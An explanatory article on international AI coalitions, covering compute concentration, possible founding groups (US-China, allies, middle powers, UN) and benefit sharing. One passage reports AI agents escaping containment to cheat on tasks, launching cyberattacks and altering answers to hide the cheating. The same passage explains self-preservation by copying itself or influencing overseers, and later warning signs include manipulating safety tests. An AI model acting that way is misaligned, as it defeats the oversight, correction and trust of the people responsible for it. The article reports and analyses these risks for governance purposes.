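# International AI coalitions for the public interest and non-aggression

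## What such a coalition is for

An international AI coalition for the public interest and non-aggression is a group of states, not necessarily all states, that make two shared commitments on artificial intelligence. The public-interest commitment is a promise to develop or share AI for stated common benefits, including benefits to other states. The non-aggression commitment is a promise not to use AI, or an advantage gained from it, to attack, coerce or subjugate other states. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, joined by leaders or ministers of eighteen other countries and the President of the European Commission. They asked companies to open their strongest models to independent testing. They also asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when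 AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

### Basic concepts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One rough measure of the frontier comes from METR, a non-profit that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each task would take a human expert. A model's score is the length of task it completes on its own at least half the time. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, or two working days, and warned that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so outsiders tend to see the frontier late.

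Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute matters to diplomats because advanced chips are much harder to copy than software. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest features. A few governments can therefore decide who trains the most advanced models, and some have already used that power. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted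 sales of certain AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. This control over any given level of capability weakens over time, because the compute cost of reaching it falls about tenfold every two years, according to estimates cited in the paper. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in four years, which many more states and firms could afford.

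Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI). His slides for European financial regulators, *The future of AI* (2025), define AGI as at least human-level on all cognitive tasks and superintelligence as superior to all humans. American officials now use the word differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and Bello points out that the order's definition clause gives "Super Intelligence" exactly the meaning of the old term. This difference could wreck a treaty, because a limit on "superintelligence" would apply to no existing system under Bengio's definition but to every spam filter under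 the American one.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models fits this definition, but a frontier model does not, because its owner can close a customer's account and every query occupies chips that another user could have had. So when Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, argues that the world should manage transformative AI as a global public good, he is recommending a policy, and governments would have to create the openness that the phrase implies. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises his position as a refusal to leave advanced AI solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. Blomquist,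 Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply the term to safety instead, which is closer to the economists' meaning. It also raises the economists' usual worry that if every state benefits from safety research whoever pays for it, each has a reason to let the others pay, and too little gets done. A coalition is one way for states to share the cost of this research.

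### Three dangers and the commitments they call for

Bengio's 2025 essay divides the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into three kinds: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He presented a similar list to the UN Security Council in September 2026. Because the risks differ in who causes the harm, no single promise covers all of them.

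Weak actors are people, such as terrorists or criminals, who today lack the skill to do large-scale damage. AI could give them that skill. *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (Bengio, 2024), an essay for the Aspen Institute, describes threats ranging from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to cyberattacks. A non-aggression commitment would do almost nothing to prevent such attacks, since these actors would not be parties to it. It would help to limit which capabilities developers may release and to set standards for how well they must guard their models against theft. The public-interest commitment would also help. A government that cannot detect an outbreak or repair its hospital software is exposed to attacks planned anywhere, and its neighbours share the consequences, so members have a selfish reason to give other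 states the means to defend themselves.

The worry about strong actors is domination. Bengio describes how this could happen, starting with AI systems that can do AI research. Training one takes tens of thousands of chips, but its owner can then run many copies at once, the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of automated workers. Some of the experts he cites think that if these workers speed up research enough, going from human-level AI to superintelligence might take between a few months and a few years. Whoever built superintelligence first might then use cyberattacks, political influence or military force to stop anyone else from building it, and might justify this by the fear that a rival would have done the same.

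A non-aggression commitment addresses this danger, which is also the greatest threat to the commitment itself. States mostly keep such promises because breaking them has consequences, and a state far enough ahead might face none. The public-interest commitment therefore also supports non-aggression, because members with real access to advanced AI do not fall so far behind that the leader can ignore them. A promise between states would not, however, protect people from their own government. Bengio also warns of a "self-coup", in which a leader already in office uses superintelligence to seize full power, and a coalition that looked only at relations between states would miss this risk.

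People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody intends harm. The argument is that an AI agent pursuing a long-term goal will usually fail if someone switches it off, whatever the goal is. A sufficiently capable agent will therefore tend to protect itself, for instance by copying itself to other computers or influencing the people who might intervene, even though nobody asked it to. This was largely theory in 2024. By September 2026, Bengio was able to report in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. These incidents are good evidence that agents will evade restrictions, but weaker evidence that this will lead to catastrophe, because people did not permanently lose control of the systems.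 Experts remain divided about the odds. In a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine learning papers, which Bengio's Aspen essay cites, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a one in ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question.

Only limits on development can address this danger, because a promise of good conduct binds an AI system's owner but can't help once the system stops obeying that owner. Bengio asked the Security Council for a rule requiring developers to convince outside experts that a system is safe before training it, and again before releasing it.

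He also insists, in the Aspen essay, that governments tackle the dangers together, because a remedy for one can worsen another. A country that races to superintelligence to keep it from its enemies raises the risk that it will dominate everyone else, and the risk that everyone, itself included, will lose control. Sharing research on how to evaluate risks makes the world safer, while sharing research that increases capabilities spreads the danger along with the benefit. The two kinds of research are hard to separate because a system that predicts harm well must itself be capable. A coalition therefore cannot simply pick the commitment its members find easiest. Generous sharing without limits would arm weak actors, and states asked to accept limits without a non-aggression commitment would have to hold back while wondering what a less scrupulous neighbour is building.

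### The case for national leadership

Many people in government reject the whole approach, most importantly in the United States, which refuses international control of AI. They believe a country best protects its people by staying ahead and applying its own laws. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the contrast at the UN General Assembly in September. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that a week later the American vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

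The case against an international body has strengths. Courts, regulators and police already exist inside states, and most frontier developers answer to either the American or the Chinese government. An international body would take years to negotiate, and a rival might sign and cheat. Bengio himself wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. Sceptics can also point to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority, which never took effect.

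*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, also describes several ways to act abroad without a new institution. A large market's domestic rules can spread abroad, as in the "Brussels Effect", where companies follow European rules everywhere because it is simpler. States can also apply existing international law to AI or give existing organisations new tasks. The review concentrates on new institutions, but notes that proposals modelled on bodies founded decades ago often underestimate how strongly states now favour extending existing norms and adapting existing institutions.

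One weakness of domestic law is that the government that made it can undo it. Bello notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order requiring developers to report models trained above a set amount of compute, and that China's final rules of 2023 exempted unreleased systems that the draft had covered. People in other countries had no say in either decision, though a failure in an American or Chinese laboratory could affect them within hours. Ho and colleagues add that national rules may fail even inside the country that adopts them, since residents can use foreign AI products and suffer from accidents that began abroad. They also expect arguments about national competitiveness to weigh more heavily against regulation as the technology advances.

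National leadership looks most convincing as an answer to misuse of commercial products, where one government can order one company to act. It is least convincing on concentration of power, because other countries have reason to fear the leading state itself. Members of a coalition would still need domestic statutes and regulators to make companies comply with whatever the coalition agreed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement dated 10 November and published on Government.nl, similarly says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone.

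### How a coalition differs from its neighbours

A universal treaty is meant to include every state. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes such a treaty. A convention would set shared objectives on benefits, risks and legitimate decision-making, and separate protocols on the most urgent problems would follow. A coalition may also be based on a treaty, but it can begin with the states that are ready to join. The drawback is that the states outside it may include those whose conduct matters most.

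The non-aggression commitment restrains what coalition members do to other states, including non-members, whereas a military alliance commits its members to defend one another against outsiders. A coalition may also offer a security assurance, which is a promise not to attack a state that accepts limits, or to help defend it. The coalition then starts to resemble an alliance, and outsiders will ask whom it is aimed at.

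A technical network, such as the one connecting national AI safety institutes, lets specialists compare testing methods and can produce much of the knowledge a coalition needs. But its members are agencies, which cannot promise that their governments will refrain from an attack or stop a training run.

### Types of institution

A coalition needs institutions to carry out its promises. *International AI Institutions* collects 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorts them into seven models, while Ho and colleagues describe four. Five types of institution recur, each with familiar precedents and problems.

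| Type | What it does | Precedent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Establishes what experts know about risks and benefits | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little settled science, and political pressure on findings |
| Standard setter | Writes common safety rules and helps states apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization | AI changes faster than the rules |
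| Inspectorate | Checks whether members comply | International Atomic Energy Agency | States need a reason to let inspectors in |
| Joint laboratory | Pools researchers and compute | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Access to frontier models, and talent drawn away from companies |
| Distributor of benefits | Gives poorer countries access to AI | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance | The same systems can do harm, and recipients may lack the infrastructure to use them |

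One organisation can combine several of these functions. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and also carries out inspections to check that it is not diverted to weapons. The Finnish-Norwegian call describes a single body that would set standards and enable verification. The review's remaining models include forums where governments negotiate and bodies that respond to emergencies.

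### Seven design choices

The choice of institution comes late in the work, because an inspectorate is useless until members have agreed what it should inspect. Anyone who designs a coalition, or has to judge one, needs answers to seven questions:

1. Who belongs, and can the coalition work without the United States or China?
2. What benefits do members owe each other and the rest of the world?
3. What uses of force or pressure do they renounce?
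4. What do they limit in the development of AI, and how does each member check the others?
5. Do they build AI jointly, or only regulate what companies and governments build separately?
6. Who decides, and who can block a decision?
7. What makes a state join, and what makes it stay once leaving would pay?

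## Choosing the founding members

Choosing the founding members comes first because they write the rules that later members must accept, and because limits on AI achieve little unless they bind the states that build it. A coalition can start with the United States and China, with the United States and its allies, with the middle powers alone, or with every state through the United Nations. Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, skill or industry to matter in AI, such as Canada, France, Japan and India.

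### Who holds the chips, models and people

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Europe has about 5% of the world total, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of AI data centres by region. These shares overstate what other governments control, because five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of their data centres are abroad.

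Frontier models are even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models, a hand-picked list of influential or record-setting systems. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of them, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France and the United Kingdom produced one each. Poleg's August 2026 chart of Epoch AI's data attributes nearly all the compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China.

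Skilled people are spread much more widely. Stanford HAI's count of leading AI authors and inventors finds about 220,000 in the United States, 50,000 in India, 49,000 in Germany, 34,000 in the United Kingdom and 31,000 in Canada. The twenty countries in the count besides the United States have about 303,000 in total. The count leaves out China, which can be compared only indirectly, by its 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. A middle-power coalition would therefore have plenty of researchers but too little computing power for them to use.

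### The United States and its allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers the most detailed plan for an allied coalition. Members would make three commitments, each meant to reinforce the others.

The founding members would first regulate their own developers. Any frontier system built or released on a member's territory would have to meet common standards aimed only at preventing global catastrophe. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. Governments could find the likely frontier developers by monitoring who uses the most cloud computing, and leave nearly everyone else alone.

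Benefit sharing would compensate states for the cost of regulating. The countries that gain most from AI would fund programmes for the rest, especially members in the Global South, and O'Keefe wants those recipients to help design the package from the start. The aid must not strengthen a state that takes it and then leaves the coalition, as giving away chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could.

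Under the third commitment, non-proliferation, members would keep high-risk AI out of the hands of non-members. They would protect model weights from theft, coordinate export controls and perhaps build restrictions into chips. O'Keefe compares the early version to COCOM, the committee Western countries used to coordinate export controls during the Cold War. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

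This threat is effective only while the members control the supply of chips. In 2024, O'Keefe estimated that the United States and its democratic allies held more than 90% of the AI chip supply chain by value. Their position still looks strong. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the current shortage of AI chips gives the United States even more leverage. But smuggling weakens the embargo. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Falling training costs will weaken the embargo further.

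O'Keefe would open membership to most states willing to accept the package, but does not settle whether they must be democracies. An independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a more confrontational coalition. In the 2024 version, which the physicist Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a group of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up quickly and hold back its adversaries to gain a lead that might be only temporary. It would turn that lead into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Isolated rivals would eventually do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had softened the terms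 somewhat. Members would still deny chips to adversaries and defend one another, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less like-minded countries could join once they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would.

From Beijing this probably looks like an ultimatum. Tegmark argues that if the West races for a lead, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because nobody yet knows how to control human-level AI and both sides would lose if either built it. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reads Amodei's later essay as an attempt to align a company with American strategy against China, and says that its proposals also suit Anthropic's commercial interests. It also notes that the essay would ban fully autonomous weapons only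 in domestic use, leaving members free to use them against other countries. This is a serious gap for a coalition that is supposed to renounce aggression.

Defenders of the allied plan can reply that an uncontested Chinese lead would be worse. Amodei fears that powerful AI could make autocratic repression permanent, and concludes that the strongest states should be democracies. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought this was the real disagreement, since someone who considers permanent tyranny more likely than loss of control will accept a race to avoid it. Defenders can add that membership is open, so no state has to stay outside. That is a fair answer to the charge of permanent exclusion, but it does little for a state that spends years outside, facing superior force with no promise that the coalition won't use it. The founders could fix this by extending their non-aggression commitment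 to non-members from the first day. Neither O'Keefe's plan nor Amodei's includes such a promise.

An allied group could start quickly because its members already coordinate export controls. The American government has also launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership that had nine signatory countries early in 2026, according to an introduction at the Hudson Institute. But American policy has been too unsteady to build on. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that the official presenting the partnership also defended the sale of certain Nvidia chips to China. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models. According to the Fudan scholars, the company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The order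 showed allies that the US government could suddenly withdraw American AI they relied on. O'Keefe had already suggested that a formal coalition should have procedures to check unilateral action by its most powerful members, and the June order gives allies a stronger reason to insist on them.

### The United States and China together

The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and are home to nearly all frontier developers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger with only two signatories. But each country sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

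*The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that rivalry need not prevent a deal. MIRI is a non-profit that wants states to halt the advance of AI until someone can build superintelligence safely, and it expects the United States and China to lead the effort. The essay cites wartime coalitions between rivals. Athens and Sparta suspended their struggle for control of Greece to fight Persia in 481 BC. Venice and Spain, competitors in the Mediterranean, joined against the Ottoman Empire in 1571. Chinese Nationalists and Communists paused their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. According to MIRI, states set aside old grievances when a threat is urgent enough, and they also become willing to spend heavily. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States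 more than 40% of its annual GDP, far more than MIRI expects a halt to cost.

But the wartime allies, such as the Greeks who fought the Persian army, could see their enemy. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, and experts disagree about how dangerous it would be. MIRI concedes that the threat is not external in the way a hostile state is, and expects it to become clearer with time. The escapes by AI agents in 2026 have made it somewhat clearer, though a government can still regard them as engineering faults that its own companies will fix.

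The analogy also leaves out the temptation to create the danger oneself. Athens could not have won by secretly raising a Persian army of its own, but the United States or China might believe it could win everything by secretly building superintelligence. MIRI itself says that some powerful actors are so tempted that deterrence would not work on them.

A coalition of rivals may not last long. Venice made a separate peace with the Ottomans in 1573, the Chinese civil war resumed in 1946, and the victors of the Second World War were soon on opposite sides of the Cold War. MIRI accepts that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and recommends planning early for what comes next, as the Allies did when they designed the postwar financial system at Bretton Woods during the war. Its examples are good evidence that enemies can start to cooperate. But the longest alliance on its list lasted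 about ten years, so they are poor evidence that enemies could sustain a halt in AI, which might have to last for decades.

A pact that covers fewer issues might hold better. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) takes its title as a premise. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, does not expect the two governments to agree on privacy, censorship, surveillance or military use. They would only have to agree on preventing catastrophe, since neither gains from AI that copies itself, evades oversight or helps someone make a biological weapon. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* offers some evidence of common ground. It finds that American state laws, Chinese frameworks, the EU's AI Act and the policy of G42, an Emirati company, are converging on testing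 for the same few dangers and promptly reporting serious incidents.

Wagman would have the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of compute. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both sides would slow or pause specified kinds of development before anyone reached it.

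Governments don't need to trust each other if they expect to lose by cheating. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating undetected and lose C if its rival caught it, and that the chance of being caught is p. On average, it benefits from cheating only if (1 − p) × G is larger than p × C. If the chance of being caught is 80%, the gain would have to be more than four times the loss. Imperfect verification can therefore work, as Wagman says. But if a government believed it was a few months from unbeatable superiority, G would be so large that no realistic penalty could deter it. This is a strong reason to slow AI development early, while such superiority is still distant and uncertain.

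Wagman's model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. In an earlier article for Fortune (2026), Wagman credits it with changing behaviour on a large scale without decades of treaty ratification, through common standards, expert review and real consequences for states that fail to comply. Wagman adds that this worked because the coalition was wide enough to make evasion costly. A pact of two has no wider market from which to exclude a cheat, so the FATF precedent supports adding members.

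The US and Chinese governments have so far aimed lower. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that they held an AI dialogue in September 2026 even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a dispute over what such talks can achieve. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries' AI, while the analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines. Brookings considers both too ambitious for the next phase. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, would be satisfied if each side learned what the other fears and how it is addressing those fears. To explain why more is difficult, Thorbecke reports that an account affiliated with China's state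 broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology.

Other countries would have mixed feelings about a pact between the United States and China, which would make catastrophe less likely but also let two governments settle the future of AI between them. Tegmark, who favours national safety standards in both countries, expects them to have an incentive to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into adopting standards too. Other states might see that as domination by two powers instead of one. The pact would also leave out Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose factories both countries' chips depend on.

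### Middle powers without either

In June 2026, leaders of government-associated AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio oversaw. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports the discussion but, under the meeting's rules, does not name most of the speakers. Several speakers wanted middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, to set up a new body, independent of both the United States and China, with authority over AI companies. They saw the two superpowers as locked in a race and uninterested in guardrails. Bengio told the meeting that countries like Canada have much to gain from AI, but that others could use it to dominate them economically.

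One policy adviser said that if Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada doesn't have the right chips. The adviser concluded that middle powers must combine to get those chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more generally that no middle power alone can match American or Chinese AI, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

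Coalition members would have to take deliberate steps to get chips. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of capacity in large data centres announced in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, more than the 21 it expects in Europe by 2031. The forecast for the whole world is about 370 gigawatts. On present plans, Europe would have a little over 5% of that, and all countries besides the United States, China and Europe about 11%.

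Middle powers have more leverage further up the supply chain. A group that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could in theory set conditions on the use of ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, which American companies also need. Using this leverage against the United States would be dangerous, since several of these places rely on American protection. It would be easier to use it to bargain for access than to stop anyone's training run. Some proposals would have middle powers negotiate through a joint trade agreement or build their own AI together.

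A second speaker in Ottawa, an advocate, was more hopeful. On a recent trip to California, the advocate had heard from people working on frontier models at the leading companies. They were very worried about the pace of development, doubted that the American government was acting in good faith, and wanted middle powers to step up. If that view is common, a middle-power regulator might find support inside the companies it hoped to regulate. But the evidence is an anonymous account of private conversations, and employees who want outside rules can't make their employers obey them.

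Such a group could still agree quickly on testing standards, safety research and aid, where it needs nobody's permission. It is less certain that its members want to act apart from Washington. BetaKit notes that in the week of the Ottawa meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition at the G7 summit, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes a consensus that Washington later secured in the G20, which includes many of the larger middle powers. The United States would probably ignore a middle-power coalition that confined itself to research, but if the members tried to regulate American companies, it would probably press them one by one. China would have reason to court them, and Roytburg reports that it is already offering the rest of the world open-source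 AI.

### All states through the UN

The great advantage of a universal body is that it would leave nobody out. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, Ryan (2026) argues that a closed group cannot do two things any serious system needs to do: verify what happens in countries where it has no access, and count on obedience from people who had no part in making the rules. Ryan particularly objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although their weaker hospitals and cyber defences leave them among the most exposed. Ryan would start with a UN General Assembly process on verification and give those countries a central place in setting standards for testing and reporting.

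The nuclear precedent partly supports this, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency covered rivals as well as friends. But Ryan also describes a failure that sceptics could cite. States spent a decade negotiating a way to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, and in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and left the talks. Ryan takes this as a reason to begin work on verification early. It is equally a reason to worry that one powerful state can block an agreement after ten years of negotiation, which is a very long time in AI.

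A UN body would nominally include all the world's chips, researchers and developers, but it would control only what the United States and China chose to put under its authority. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, Werbach (2025) expects American hostility to global AI governance to increase China's influence in international organisations, though those organisations may come to matter less. Greater Chinese influence would confirm American suspicions and make the United States even less likely to take part.

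### Comparison and a possible order

The compute shares below combine Epoch AI's and Europe 2031's estimates, which use different methods, so they are approximate. The talent figures leave out China.

| Starting group | Chips | Talent and frontier developers | Speed | Left out | Likely response from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | About 82% of compute | Nearly all frontier developers; 42% of counted talent, plus China's | Fast once both want it, which they do not yet | Chip-making states and everyone who bears the risk | Relief, mixed with fear of rule by two powers |
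| United States and allies | More than three-quarters of compute and most of the supply chain | Most frontier developers; over four-fifths of counted talent | Fast, if Washington is steady | China and much of the Global South | China races harder and courts the states left out |
| Middle powers alone | At most 18% of compute, but key chip factories | Few developers near the frontier; 58% of counted talent | Fast on research and standards, slow on anything binding | Both leading states | American pressure on individual members; Chinese offers |
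| All states through the UN | All of it on paper | All of them on paper | Years, perhaps a decade | Nobody | No outsiders, but the strongest members may ignore it |

No group on this list is both ready to act and able to control frontier AI. A coalition's designers can address this by staggering when commitments begin.

Middle powers could found the coalition now, write its rules with a few developing countries, and start on safety research, common tests and benefit sharing. They would need the chip-making states early to give the group bargaining power. They should also commit to non-aggression at once, including toward non-members, because they give up little by doing so while they are weak and it reassures both superpowers about the coalition they might join.

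The United States and China would join next, on identical published terms. If the United States joined first and began enforcing limits with its allies, the coalition would become the one that Tegmark and the Fudan scholars object to. Binding limits on frontier development could therefore take effect only when both countries had accepted them, so that neither had to hold back alone. A narrow pact like the one Wagman proposes could be agreed before the wider coalition forms and prepare for it. The remaining states could join whenever they were ready to meet the terms, and the UN could register the agreement and give non-members a place to question it.

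## Deciding what benefits members owe each other and the world

Most countries that might join a coalition have no frontier AI developer, and they will want to know what they get for accepting its rules. Benefit sharing means giving other states access to AI services, computing power, knowledge or income from AI. Governments find it easy to promise this in general terms. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft agreement, would have each party "collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to spread the benefits of safe AI worldwide. A government could meet that obligation by doing very little, such as attending one meeting a year.

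An outsider can check a promise only if it names the recipient, the supplier, the thing supplied, the date and any conditions. Instead of promising "AI for all", members might promise that from 1 January 2028, every member that hosts a frontier developer will give the health ministry of each low-income member 10 billion tokens of free AI use a month, as long as the ministry reports serious incidents within 72 hours. (A token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word.) An auditor could check the usage logs to see whether a member had kept this promise.

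A benefit clause needs a consequence for failure as well as a precise target, because precision alone doesn't make governments pay. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) report in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. The countries that miss it are publicly known but face no penalty.

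### What members can share

Shared benefits can also do harm. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing, alongside redistributing income and transferring technology. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| What members share | Value to the recipient | Cost to the giver | Danger of spreading harmful capabilities |
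|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | High for states that test or regulate AI, lower for others | Low once someone has done the research | Low for tests and incident reports, higher for research that also improves models |
| Access to AI services | High where people have electricity, internet and devices | Moderate, since every query uses chips | Moderate, because the supplier can monitor use and block abusers |
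| Computing power or model weights | High for states with enough engineers | High, in scarce chips or lost commercial secrets | High, especially for weights, which nobody can recall |
| Income | High everywhere | High, and unpopular with voters and shareholders | Low, unless the recipient buys chips with it |

Only safety knowledge is naturally a public good, meaning that everyone can use it without using it up. Blomquist and colleagues note that the chips, funding and skilled staff behind it are different, because whatever one country uses is unavailable to another and the owner can refuse to share it. The same is true of income. Model weights can be copied for almost nothing, but the owner can keep them secret, which makes them a club good. Published weights meet the definition of a public good, even if the public would be safer without them.

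Members mainly have to agree who pays for safety research, because everyone can use the result, but with chips and money they also have to agree who gets how much. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the best way to fund work depends on the problem. Some problems, such as finding a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, need a single breakthrough, so it makes sense to concentrate money on them. Monitoring is only as good as it is in the weakest country, so money for it should go to the states with the least capacity. Common testing standards need nearly everyone to take part, or developers will move to wherever the rules are loosest.

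Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, met in Venice in 2024 and called AI safety a global public good. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces their statement, which proposes independent research funds that would eventually grow to a third of all AI research and development. The proposal sets this target but includes no date for reaching it or plan for dividing the cost.

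Blomquist and colleagues also explain where the label misleads. If safety belongs to everyone, the few companies and governments that create most of the danger can treat safety as everyone's job. Companies may spend less on safety research if they expect to give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that shared responsibility means bearing an equal burden for a problem they did little to cause, as many felt in climate negotiations. They may also suspect that safety rules will slow their development.

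The label also hides the overlap between safety research and capabilities work, so developers can present capabilities work as safety research, a practice known as safety-washing. A coalition can limit this by listing what members must publish. Testing protocols, incident-response procedures, monitoring tools and shutdown mechanisms belong on that list because Blomquist and colleagues consider them fairly easy to separate from capabilities work. Members would have to judge research on controlling advanced systems case by case.

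Access to AI services is worth more to most countries than research papers, because a clinic can use a model without employing anyone who could build one. According to Dennis and colleagues, a year of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription in January 2025 cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. The price per query was already falling fast, and people in more than 150 countries had downloaded free models, so markets may spread many of the benefits unaided. But people need an internet connection to use even a cheap model. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. For many countries, the most useful first benefit would be a cable or a cell tower, and sharing these poses very little danger.

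Suppliers can limit misuse by keeping a model on their own computers, watching how people use it and blocking those who abuse it. The same control would let a supplier's government threaten a country that has built its public services around the model. Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the main problems with benefit sharing. Access can end suddenly, as it did when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after the American order of June 2026.

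Computing power lets a country build models for its own languages and diseases if it has the engineers, but many leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A supplier can lend computing power through the cloud instead of shipping chips, which makes it easier to check that nobody is training a dangerous model and to cut off access if somebody is. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends protecting the borrower with published eligibility criteria, independent review and software that users can move to another provider.

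*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for partners to share a model they have trained together. Users could send their queries to a central system, or the partners could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. A country with its own copy of the weights is much harder to cut off, but each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

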